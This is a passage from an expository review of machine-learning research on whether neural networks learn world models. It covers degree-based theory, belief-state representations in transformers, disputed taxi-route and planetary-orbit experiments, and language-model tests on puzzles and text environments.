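The *degree* of a function is the number of variables in its largest product, which is two here. The degrees of a function's outputs add up, and so do the degrees of successive steps. Zhang and colleagues assume that training finds the solution with the lowest total degree.

Suppose the latent variables are the states of three lamps, z₁, z₂ and z₃, with 1 for on and −1 for off. A log records whether the first lamp is on (x₁), whether the second matches the first (x₂), and whether the third matches the second (x₃), with 1 for a match. To recover the lamps from the log, a network has to compute

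z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₁x₂, z₃ = x₁x₂x₃

This representation has a total degree of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If the only task is to report the third lamp, computing x₁x₂x₃ directly has degree 3, while recovering all three lamps and then reading off the third has degree 7.

Their Theorem 4.1 states that, for a single task, a solution that uses a representation of the latent variables never has a lower total degree than the direct solution. Each product in the final step multiplies some of the recovered variables, so its degree in terms of the log is at most the sum of those variables' degrees. The direct solution therefore never has a higher degree than the representation, even without counting the final step.

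A network trained on several tasks needs to build the representation only once. Suppose it also has to output z₁ + z₃, z₂ + z₃ and z₁ + z₂ + z₃. Each of these has degree three when computed from the log and degree one when computed from the lamps.

| Tasks | Total degree, directly from the log | Total degree, via the lamps |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| Three | 9 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| Four | 12 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

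Theorem 4.3 guarantees that the representation lowers the total degree if it reduces the tasks' combined degree by more than d², where d is the number of latent variables. The representation has d outputs, each with a degree of at most d, so it adds at most d² to the total. For d = 3, it adds at most 9, so ten tasks that each drop by one degree are enough. Fewer tasks can be enough if their degrees drop further or the representation adds less, as with the lamps.

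Some tasks become harder, though. The log already records whether the third lamp matches the second as x₃, but computing this from the lamps takes the product z₂z₃. If the tasks were a random sample of all possible functions, such gains and losses would cancel out, and the tasks would be equally hard on average under every representation that preserves the information. The true latent variables have an advantage only if tasks that are simple in terms of them are more common than they would be in a random sample.

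Under this condition, Theorem 4.8 shows that the solution with the lowest total degree recovers the latent variables, except that it may reorder them or swap 1 and −1. Observations alone could not identify these variables, but the result requires strong assumptions. The observation must determine the latent variables completely, every combination of them must occur, and the number of tasks must grow without limit. Training must also find the solution with the lowest total degree.

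Some of the tasks must have degree one, meaning that their answers are essentially latent variables themselves. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample with three variables in which no task has degree one. With three lamps, for example, a network could represent whether the first lamp is on and whether each of the others matches it. Tasks of degree two or three would then be just as simple on average as with the true states, so training would not favour the true states. Zhang and colleagues believe that such cases are rare with more variables, but they have not proved it.

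The result also depends on the network's architecture, because a function that is simple to write as a sum of products may be hard for a particular network to build. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions. Such networks can fit a cubic curve closely within the training range but continue in straight lines outside it. Replacing half of the ReLU units with units that either output their input unchanged or square it greatly improved predictions outside the range. The same change helped a transformer predict the motion of thrown and colliding objects at new speeds and sizes, although the unmodified transformer also had almost no training error. These experiments were small, and they show the effect of architecture more directly than the recovery of latent variables by either network.

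### Diverse training data

The lamp example suggests that varied data favour a model of the process because one model can serve many purposes. Othello-GPT gives some support to this, since the version trained on random games came much closer to recovering the rules than the one trained on championship games. Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference between networks trained on random taxi routes and those trained on the shortest routes.

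In 2025, Wurgaft and colleagues studied diversity more directly by varying the number of tasks in the training data. In one of their settings, each task is like an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and a transformer has to predict the next draw from the previous ones. It can either memorize the training urns and work out which one the draws came from, or use a more general method, estimating the mix from the draws, which also works for new urns. Transformers trained on few tasks memorized them, while those trained on many used the general method. With longer training, some networks switched from the general method to memorization, and the switch came later when there were more tasks.

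This is the opposite order from grokking, so longer training does not always lead to the more general solution. It is also unclear what counts as the generating process. If the training data come from exactly 50 urns, a network that has memorized those 50 models the source of its data more accurately than one that has learned the general solution, and it does worse only when someone adds a new urn.

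Diverse data may also be insufficient if they cover a domain too thinly. Yildirim and Paul point out that experiments such as Othello-GPT sample a small domain very densely, and that every square of the board has its own token. Ordinary text names the parts of a situation in many ways and leaves many of them out. Even very large collections of text may not cover a complicated physical domain as densely as 20 million games cover Othello.

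### Tracking beliefs about hidden states

A predictor that knows the process exactly still has to work out which state it is in. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that began with the study of chaotic systems, describes how the best possible predictor does this. It keeps a *belief state*, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. After a new symbol x, the new belief in state j is proportional to

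Σᵢ (old belief in state i) × (chance that state i produces x and moves to j)

The 0-1-random process has three hidden states, since the next symbol can be the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit. If the predictor joins the sequence at an unknown point and sees 1, 0, 1, its beliefs change as follows:

| Seen so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
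|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The predictor gives the next symbol the same probabilities after "10" as after "101", but the two beliefs lead to different predictions for the symbol after that. If the next symbol is 0, a 1 must follow in the first case and another 0 in the second. A predictor that carries only its belief forward therefore has to represent the two beliefs differently to predict later symbols correctly.

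Each belief state is a list of probabilities, so one can plot it as a point. With three hidden states, the points lie inside a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. *Transformers learn factored representations*, a 2026 paper, notes that nearby points correspond to similar predictions about the whole future, which is why the arrangement of the points matters. For some processes, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

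Shai and colleagues looked for such a pattern in a transformer trained on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. They fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the network's last layer to the correct belief states. The resulting points closely resembled the predicted fractal, even for inputs they had not used to fit the map, and the pattern emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the map was not just imposing the pattern on arbitrary activations.

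In Mess3, the beliefs and the probabilities of the next symbol contain the same information, so Shai and colleagues also used a process that produces two random digits followed by their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the distances between the network's representations of them, while differences in the next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31 per cent. The network had therefore encoded information about the future that it did not need for its immediate prediction. The full pattern was spread across the layers rather than contained in any single one.

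These experiments show that the network encodes the beliefs, but Shai and colleagues state that they did not test whether it uses them. The beliefs also concern only the smallest process that could produce the data, since infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same symbols. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), if a process's description contains nothing redundant, its belief states correspond to the states of the smallest optimal predictor. Perfect prediction does not require a linear pattern, because a hand-built transformer solves the XOR process perfectly without one.

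### How transformers approximate the beliefs

A transformer depends less than a recurrent network on maintaining a belief state, because it can look up earlier symbols. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* notes that predicting the next symbol does not guarantee that the network's final activations form a belief state, but proves that they do if the current activations and the next symbol are also enough to predict the next activations. One can then repeatedly predict a symbol and update the activations, so the original activations must contain everything relevant to the future. Ordinary training does not require the activations to be predictable in this way.

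*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examined how a one-layer transformer arrives at the pattern for Mess3. The belief rule works one symbol at a time, but attention combines all earlier symbols at once. The paper found that attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each symbol, with less weight for older ones. In one version of the process, each symbol counted 0.55 times as much as the one after it. The corrections form a fractal, but it differs from the correct one because a symbol's effect should depend on the symbols before it. The neurons after the attention step then produce approximately the correct beliefs.

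When weights shrink like this, a symbol eight places further back has less than one per cent of the weight, so a predictor that uses only recent symbols can be nearly as good. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found such a predictor in a small transformer trained on a single process with three hidden states. The transformer's attention concentrated on recent symbols, and its output weights were almost identical to those of the best linear predictor that uses the last eight symbols. It did not need to infer the rules of the process from each sequence, because the rules never changed.

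Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested whether the theory extends to language models not trained on these processes. They gave six openly available models 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden processes. After many letters, the models predicted the next letter well, and linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer, where 1 is a perfect fit. In two of the four families of processes, the activations gave more information about the beliefs than the correct next-letter probabilities did.

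Balcells and colleagues then replaced the activations at the last ten positions with those corresponding to other beliefs. Doing this in the later layers shifted the models' predictions to match the new beliefs, often about as well as they had matched the original ones. Inserting random beliefs did not. But each belief also determines the probabilities of the next letter, so the edits may have worked through those probabilities alone. Whether the models also use the other information in the beliefs to predict later letters remains open. The researchers had also selected processes with low randomness and distinctive patterns of beliefs, on which the models were known to do well.

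The models' predictions were less accurate than the probes might suggest. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models, typically predicted about as well as a method that used only the last three to five letters. Dai and colleagues compared 12 language models with several known algorithms on 75 processes and found that none of the algorithms matched the models' behaviour in every case. They also found that later computation bypassed some of the information in earlier layers. A language model may therefore encode good beliefs and still base its output on something simpler.

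### High performance with little internal order

In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that larger networks were more likely to develop an orderly model of a sorting task. The compression argument might suggest the opposite, because smaller networks have less room for anything else. The researchers trained 475 small transformers to sort six or eight numbers by swapping neighbours, with a reward when the list was in order. The networks' embedding dimension, the number of values that represent each item, ranged from 2 to 128.

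With six numbers, over 99 per cent of networks with more than 16 dimensions always chose a correct swap. Many of the networks ranked the whole list internally, with larger attention values for larger numbers, and tended to swap the neighbours whose values differed most. Bhalla and colleagues measured the share of number pairs that this ranking put in the right order. Among networks with near-perfect accuracy, the share was close to the 50 per cent expected by chance in those with the fewest dimensions. It rose to an average of 87 per cent at about 30 dimensions, well beyond the size at which accuracy stopped improving.

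Part of the explanation may be that the measure detects the order in only one place, and a small network could store it elsewhere. But a network can choose a correct swap without ranking the whole list, since any two neighbours in the wrong order will do. Once it always finds such a pair, a better ranking cannot improve its accuracy. The extra dimensions made an orderly representation easier to learn, even though the task does not require one.

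## Two disputed experiments: taxi routes and planetary orbits

Vafa and his co-authors tested networks that give directions through Manhattan and, in a separate experiment, a network that predicts the positions of planets. The networks predicted almost perfectly, but their tests suggested that the networks had no coherent model of the streets or of gravity. Other researchers have since used a different method, looking inside these networks or similar ones, and disputed that conclusion.

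### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues started with the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each leading from one intersection to another. They turned each ride into a sequence that names the origin and the destination, lists the moves as compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and finishes with an end marker. The sequences don't name the intersections along the way, but no intersection has two outgoing streets in the same direction, so the origin and the moves determine where the taxi is.

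The researchers trained a separate transformer on each of three sets of routes. The first set contained 2.9 million shortest routes. The second contained 31 million routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks. The networks gave valid directions for 96 to 99 per cent of new origin-destination pairs, and 97 per cent of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

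The researchers then applied their compression and distinction tests, in which a state is the current intersection and the destination. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen move with the legal move to which it gave the lowest probability.

| Test | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
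| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of moves replaced | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of moves replaced | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The random-walk network almost always distinguishes different states, but half the time it treats two routes to the same state differently. These failures may be less serious than they sound, because the compression test is strict. The network fails a comparison if it wrongly rejects even one move in any of the 30 continuations. If each continuation has 70 moves, one comparison covers 2,100 moves. A network that wrongly rejected one move in 3,000, independently of the others, would fail about half of the comparisons.

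Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the network's directions. Their algorithm kept the real intersections, followed the directions for 6,400 pairs of origin and destination, and added a false street only when no real one matched a move. The map for the random-walk network contained streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would have to pass over the streets in between. For comparison, the researchers took correct directions and changed moves at random, at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

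They concluded that the network was far from having recovered the street map. But someone with a perfect map could also give impossible directions if they were wrong about their location.

### Inside the random-walk network

In a preprint from September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues argue that this is what happens. They examined the large random-walk network, which has 48 layers. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections to get a direction in activation space. They then inferred the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. In layer 18, this method was correct 99.7 per cent of the time on new rides.

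To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi was at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the network's activations and added the second's. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that leads from the second intersection to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8 per cent of cases when the researchers used random intersections. In a larger experiment, the edit worked more than half the time for 94 per cent of the 4,202 intersections they could test.

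Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the network encodes the streets between intersections. They inserted an intersection's direction into the activations, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most at the next step. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of the streets. Linear probes could also predict where each legal move would lead, with 89.2 per cent accuracy at intersections left out of the probes' training. The network therefore encodes how its states change as well as what they are.

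The model keeps track of the taxi by drawing on its own record of earlier positions. When the researchers removed the position information from all earlier steps, they could read the current position only 14.8 per cent of the time on rides of about 30 moves, compared with 99.8 per cent before. When they kept the last six positions, the figure was 91.7 per cent. Removing information about the taxi's moves made little difference. This is closer to updating a state step by step than to the shortcuts that add up all the moves at once.

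The network also encodes the compass direction from the taxi to its destination. Without this information, it reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away 23 per cent of the time, down from 94 per cent, but more than 99 per cent of its moves were still legal. Staying on the streets and finding the destination therefore depend on different parts of the network's activity.

### How a good map produces illegal moves

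The network represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation among these directions lies in only 244 dimensions. The directions therefore overlap. On average, each is 48 degrees from the closest other one, while unrelated directions would be at right angles.

Suppose the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 100. An intersection 48 degrees away then has a signal of 67, so random activity only has to overcome a difference of 33 to make the wrong intersection's signal stronger. If the true signal falls to 50, the difference is 17. When the wrong signal is stronger, the network may choose a move that is legal at that intersection but not at the true one.

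Most such confusions are harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. This grouping protects the network from some of its own errors, and the network can still tell the grouped intersections apart. Vafa, Chang and colleagues counted a tendency to group states by their legal moves as a weakness in their experiments on Othello.

The signal is weakest when the taxi has made many moves but is still far from its destination, which seldom happens in training. Origin and destination are typically nine moves apart in the training data but 32 in the test used to reconstruct the map. Beckmann and colleagues counted the steps at which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These made up 0.1 per cent of steps on ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent in the test, but accounted for 57 per cent of the rides that left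 the streets.

They identified four patterns of failure that covered 93.5 per cent of the illegal moves. Removing the random activity from the part of the activations that encodes position lowered the probability of illegal moves by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the pattern. They also tried strengthening the true position after every move:

| Measure | Before | With the true position strengthened |
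|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Destination reached, 75% of moves replaced | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The 63.1 per cent is higher than the original 51 per cent, which had a standard error of five points. This repair gives the network its correct position, so it shows that the network can use a clear signal, but it doesn't show that the network could have produced one. Many failures remain, especially after detours.

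The compression score fell for a related reason. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, they could read the same, correct intersection from the activations at the end of both routes. The network went wrong later, during the long continuations. To confirm this, they took two fixed routes of 12 moves to each of 60 intersections and changed only the destination:

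| Moves from the intersection to the destination | Compression | Illegal moves per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 12–20 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 31–45 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| 46–60 | 0.40 | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 0.17 | 9.18 |

A network has recovered the street map, by Vafa and colleagues' definition, only if it passes at every distance, so their finding that this network had not recovered it still stands. The reanalysis undermines the further inference that the network's internal map is incoherent.

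### The networks trained on shortest routes

The preprint's argument concerns the random-walk network, and its appendices show that the result does not carry over to the other two.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Probe predicts where a move leads | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
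| Intersections whose direction reveals all legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when researchers set the compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |

The first row understates the shortest-route network's performance because the result depends on the method used to read the position. Comparing activations with the averages gave the right position 53.9 per cent of the time, but a trained linear probe did so 92.3 per cent of the time, in line with the original study. The other rows still indicate a poor map. The shortest-route networks do have a working compass, which may be much of what they need for ordinary rides that head straight for the destination. A detour takes them to places where the compass alone is not enough to determine which moves are legal.

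The amount of training does not explain the difference. The network trained on routes with traffic is the same size as the random-walk network and processed more text, about 8.4 billion tokens over five passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion in a single pass. The random walks included three times as many different sequences, but the variety of turns within them probably matters too. They approach each intersection from many sides and leave it by every street, while shortest routes mostly use a few ways through. As with Othello, the network trained on less purposeful behaviour learned more about the rules.

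### Predicting planetary orbits

In the early 17th century, Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law for the force between the sun and each planet, and this law also applied to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns about the force.

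A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. The simulations recorded the positions of all the bodies every week or every six months. Each coordinate ranged from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun) and was divided into 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU wide. The transformer predicted which bins the bodies would occupy next, and on new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

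Such a high R² is less impressive than it looks, because planets move little between observations. The published errors imply that repeating a planet's last position would give an R² of about 0.998, measured against always guessing the average position on its orbit. The network's mean squared error one step ahead was still about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force between the sun and a planet, which Newton's law gives as

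F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. On our own solar system, they gave the network the true forces for 1 per cent of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They next fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program that searches for a formula relating its predictions to the true masses and distances. For five samples of the predictions, the program found five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

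For comparison, the researchers used an *oracle*, a simple program that receives the true masses, positions and velocities and bases its predictions on the two most similar labelled cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues interpret the five formulas as a sign that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples were drawn at random from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, so its law can't have changed between them. Three of the formulas leave out distance, and their values can vary by less than a factor of two, while the planets' masses alone vary by a factor of 10,000. The predictions probably contained so little information about the force that the program was fitting formulas to noise. The network still failed to predict the force, but that failure gives little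 reason to believe that it follows five strange laws.

### Whether the coordinates reveal the masses

The oracle was given the masses, while the network had to infer them from the coordinates. The coordinates are enough to determine the sun's mass. With distances in AU, times in years and masses relative to our sun, Kepler's third law gives the mass as a³/T², where a is half the length of the ellipse and T is the time for one orbit. A planet with a = 4 takes eight years to orbit a sun like ours, but only four years if the sun is four times as heavy. Bins of 0.014 AU are fine enough to tell these two orbits apart.

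The planet's mass is different because it cancels out of the planet's motion. A planet that is twice as heavy experiences twice the force but needs twice the force to change its course, so it follows the same orbit. Its mass could affect the motion of other planets, but the simulation left out the forces between planets. It could also make its sun move slightly. A planet 20 AU from a sun like ours, with 1/100,000 of the sun's mass (the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale), would move the sun by about 0.0002 AU, or about one seventieth of a bin. Only the heaviest planets in wide orbits could shift their sun by a whole bin, and Vafa, Chang and colleagues call the sun's movements negligible.

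So for most of these systems, nobody could calculate the force's strength from the coordinates alone, even knowing Newton's laws perfectly. To make this easier, the researchers included two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data. One is enough in principle, because F × r² is the same everywhere on an orbit. In one of their examples, the force on a planet at (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵, so F × r² is 0.0212. When the planet reaches (−20.28, −15.66), the force must be 0.0212/656.5, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the network could use this method only if it had stored a separate value of F × r² for each of the 1,000 test systems during fine-tuning. The oracle, by contrast, could use the masses to find similar cases.

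The test on our solar system avoids this problem. The researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the masses. The force always points towards the sun, so the network then only had to work out the planet's direction and relative distance from the sun, yet it did poorly. The solar system result is therefore better evidence for the original conclusion than the five formulas are.

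They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, using positions relative to the centre of mass. The heavier body is always closer to that centre, so a single observation is enough to calculate the ratio of the masses. The search again returned a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, so missing information about the masses does not explain all of the failures.

### Bins, short memories and the effect of fine-tuning

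Two responses from February 2026 offer other explanations. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to the bins. The network represents each bin by a vector that starts out random, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. In the published network, the best linear readout of the bins' positions had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. They argue that without an accurate map of space, the network can't calculate distances and therefore can't calculate forces.

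This can't be entirely right, because a network that predicts positions almost perfectly must represent where the bins are in some form. Liu and colleagues accept that it may do so in a way that a linear readout misses. They also trained small transformers on simple waves and found that the quality of the map depends on both the number of bins, V, and the number of training tokens, D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

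With twice as many bins, a network therefore needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

They then trained new transformers on a simpler task, with one planet and a sun whose mass never changed, using the coordinates themselves instead of bins. Small errors quickly added up when these networks continued an orbit from their own predictions, often sending the planet into the sun. Adding noise to the positions during training prevented this, and the networks then predicted better than the best ones with bins. What they encoded depended on how many past positions they could see:

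| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough for a prediction because, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given 100 positions can instead work out the ellipse and continue along it. Liu and colleagues call this method Keplerian, and call the method that uses the force Newtonian. The Keplerian networks predicted more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would not favour learning the force.

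The same formula weakens the evidence for a Newtonian model. It can be rearranged to express the acceleration as a linear combination of three positions, two of which the network receives as input and one of which it predicts. A linear probe for the horizontal or vertical component of the force may therefore detect little more than the network's prediction. This does not apply to the force's magnitude, which is not a linear function of the positions. In Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's terms, such a representation of the force is hardly emergent.

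The Keplerian networks resemble the transformer that tracks a counter by adding up all its moves. They describe the orbit correctly, but not how each position leads to the next. If a passing star deflected the planet halfway through the record, a network that uses only two positions could follow the new orbit almost at once, while one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would combine positions from the old and new orbits. Liu and colleagues expect only the Newtonian networks to work in situations far from their training data, but they did not test this.

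Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes a network's weights and so may destroy the knowledge it is meant to reveal. They instead trained linear probes on networks with fixed weights. They report that these probes recovered physical quantities, including the inverse-square dependence of gravity, with correlations above 0.90 for orbits and fluids outside the training distribution. Tests based on further training could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning changed the network's deeper layers, which came to rely on constants such as mass instead of quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance.

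This is evidence that the original network encoded something close to the force. It is weaker evidence that the network had a Newtonian model, because the distance to the sun is also useful for fitting ellipses. It also does not refute Vafa, Chang and colleagues on the question they asked, which was what a network carries over when it learns a new task. A network that loses its physics during fine-tuning has not carried it over.

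### What each kind of test can establish

A behavioural test shows how reliable a system is on the inputs it covers. If a taxi network sends drivers the wrong way after a detour, that matters whatever map it contains. But the test can't show whether the fault lies in the map, in how the network tracks its position or in how it chooses moves. Good scores can also be misleading. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk network through training and measured a compression score of 0.40 very early, when fewer than 2 per cent of its rides stayed on the streets. The score was this high because the network produced the same wrong continuations for both of the routes being compared.

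A probe can show that a network contains information, but only when compared with a suitable control. A linear probe for the intersections' latitude had an R² of 0.99 in the trained random-walk network, but 0.53 in an untrained one. The directions that best predict a quantity may also differ from those the network uses. In the shortest-route network, the trained probe read the position much more accurately than the averages did. Yet edits along the probe's directions produced the intended move in only 20.5 per cent of cases, compared with 35.5 per cent for the averages. A probe that works on ordinary rides may also fail on unusual ones.

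The evidence for a map in the random-walk network is stronger than the evidence for Newton's law in the orbit networks because it includes interventions, which can show that a network's output depends on what it encodes. Liu and colleagues used only probes on the orbit networks. A comparable intervention would increase the encoded force and check whether the predicted path bends more sharply. Even a successful intervention is evidence only about the situations in which researchers tried it, such as taxis one move from their destination.

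An unsuccessful edit is harder to interpret. When the test inserted an intersection and a move into the smaller random-walk network, the correct next intersection was among the top five for 59 per cent of streets partway through training, but for only 32 per cent at the end. Over the same period, probes for the next intersection improved from 72 to 83 per cent, and the network coped better with detours. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the network had come to rely on several earlier positions, while the test supplies only one. The edit suited the network less well by the end, even though the network's map had probably improved.

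Fine-tuning shows how readily a network can apply what it has learned to another task. A network may do poorly because it never learned the relevant structure, because fine-tuning damaged that structure, or because the input lacks necessary information, such as a planet's mass. It may also do well entirely because of the new training. Internò and colleagues report such a case with simulated supernova explosions, where fine-tuned networks seemed to do well even though the original networks had failed to learn to predict the explosions.

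## What large language models and agents show

A network trained on taxi routes learns from a single process, and researchers can check its directions against the street map. A large language model learns from the writing of cooks, chess players, novelists and programmers, so its data comes from many processes. Nobody could write down the true states and rules of most of these processes.

Text can teach a model how the world changes. In "She dropped the glass and it shattered", the first four words describe an action and the rest describe its result. A model needs some knowledge of glass to predict the result and some knowledge of people to predict the action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that learning to predict the next token in a record of alternating actions and observations can likewise teach a model both what actions do and which actions an agent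 takes. To find out what a model has learned, researchers test it in small domains whose rules they know or in new domains they invent.

### Seating puzzles and altered rules

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied their compression and distinction tests to eight language models, using puzzles about three people and three seats. The state is the set of seatings that fit all the statements so far. Six seatings are possible at first, and the statement "Person A is sitting in seat 2" leaves two. The statement "Person B is two seats away from person C" leaves the same two, because B and C must be at the ends. A model that keeps track of the possible seatings should accept the same further statements after either one.

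| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements determined all three seats, but scored only 0.21 on compression. The best compression score was 0.53, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 40 per cent. Accuracy did not reliably predict the other two scores. The smaller Qwen model failed 12 per cent of the puzzles but matched GPT-4 on both scores.

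A model can solve a complete puzzle by working through the statements when asked, without keeping track of the possible seatings. The compression scores indicate that the models' judgements also depended on how the statements described a situation, much as GPT-4's answer about balancing changed when "ball" was replaced with "sphere". As in the taxi experiment, though, one inconsistent judgement is enough for a model to fail a comparison.

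*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) altered the rules of familiar tasks. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where columns carry at nine instead of ten and addition otherwise works the same way. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes such a task as a function f_w that maps an input x to an output y under the rules of a world w. Someone who has learned the general procedure should be able to apply it under a different w.

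On 11 tasks of this kind, GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM-2 did much worse under the altered rules, whether or not the prompt asked them to reason step by step. In most cases they still did better than chance. GPT-4 usually passed a separate test of whether the models understood the new rules, so misunderstanding can't explain the whole drop in performance. The survey concludes that the models have some abstract ability but often rely on narrow procedures that don't transfer well. The drop doesn't prove that the models lack a general procedure, because people who add easily in base 10 would also make more mistakes in base 9.

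These results describe models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models have faced a harder version of the problem, in which they must predict or discover an environment's rules while acting in it.

### Predicting the next state in text environments

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can simulate an environment. The model received the record of an episode and the agent's latest action, then predicted the environment's next message and whether the agent had completed its task. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched exactly. The five environments were ALFWorld (household tasks), ScienceWorld (science tasks), TextWorld (text adventures), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and StableToolBench (calls to software tools).

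| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 46.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% | 48.9% |

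Li and colleagues take the improvement from three examples as a sign that the models had already learned how such environments behave. But some of the improvement must come from the wording of the examples, because an exact match requires the environment's own wording, which a model can copy without learning what actions do. Without examples, GPT-5 did worse in ALFWorld than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, which scored 45.2 per cent, although GPT-5 is unlikely to have learned less about how household environments behave.

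Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of recorded episodes made a small model nearly perfect at simulating ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. In those two environments, the model also received a full description of the starting state, so it did not have to guess what was in a closed drawer. Memorized layouts can't explain the result, because even with new layouts and room types, agents succeeded about as often inside the fine-tuned models as in the real ALFWorld.

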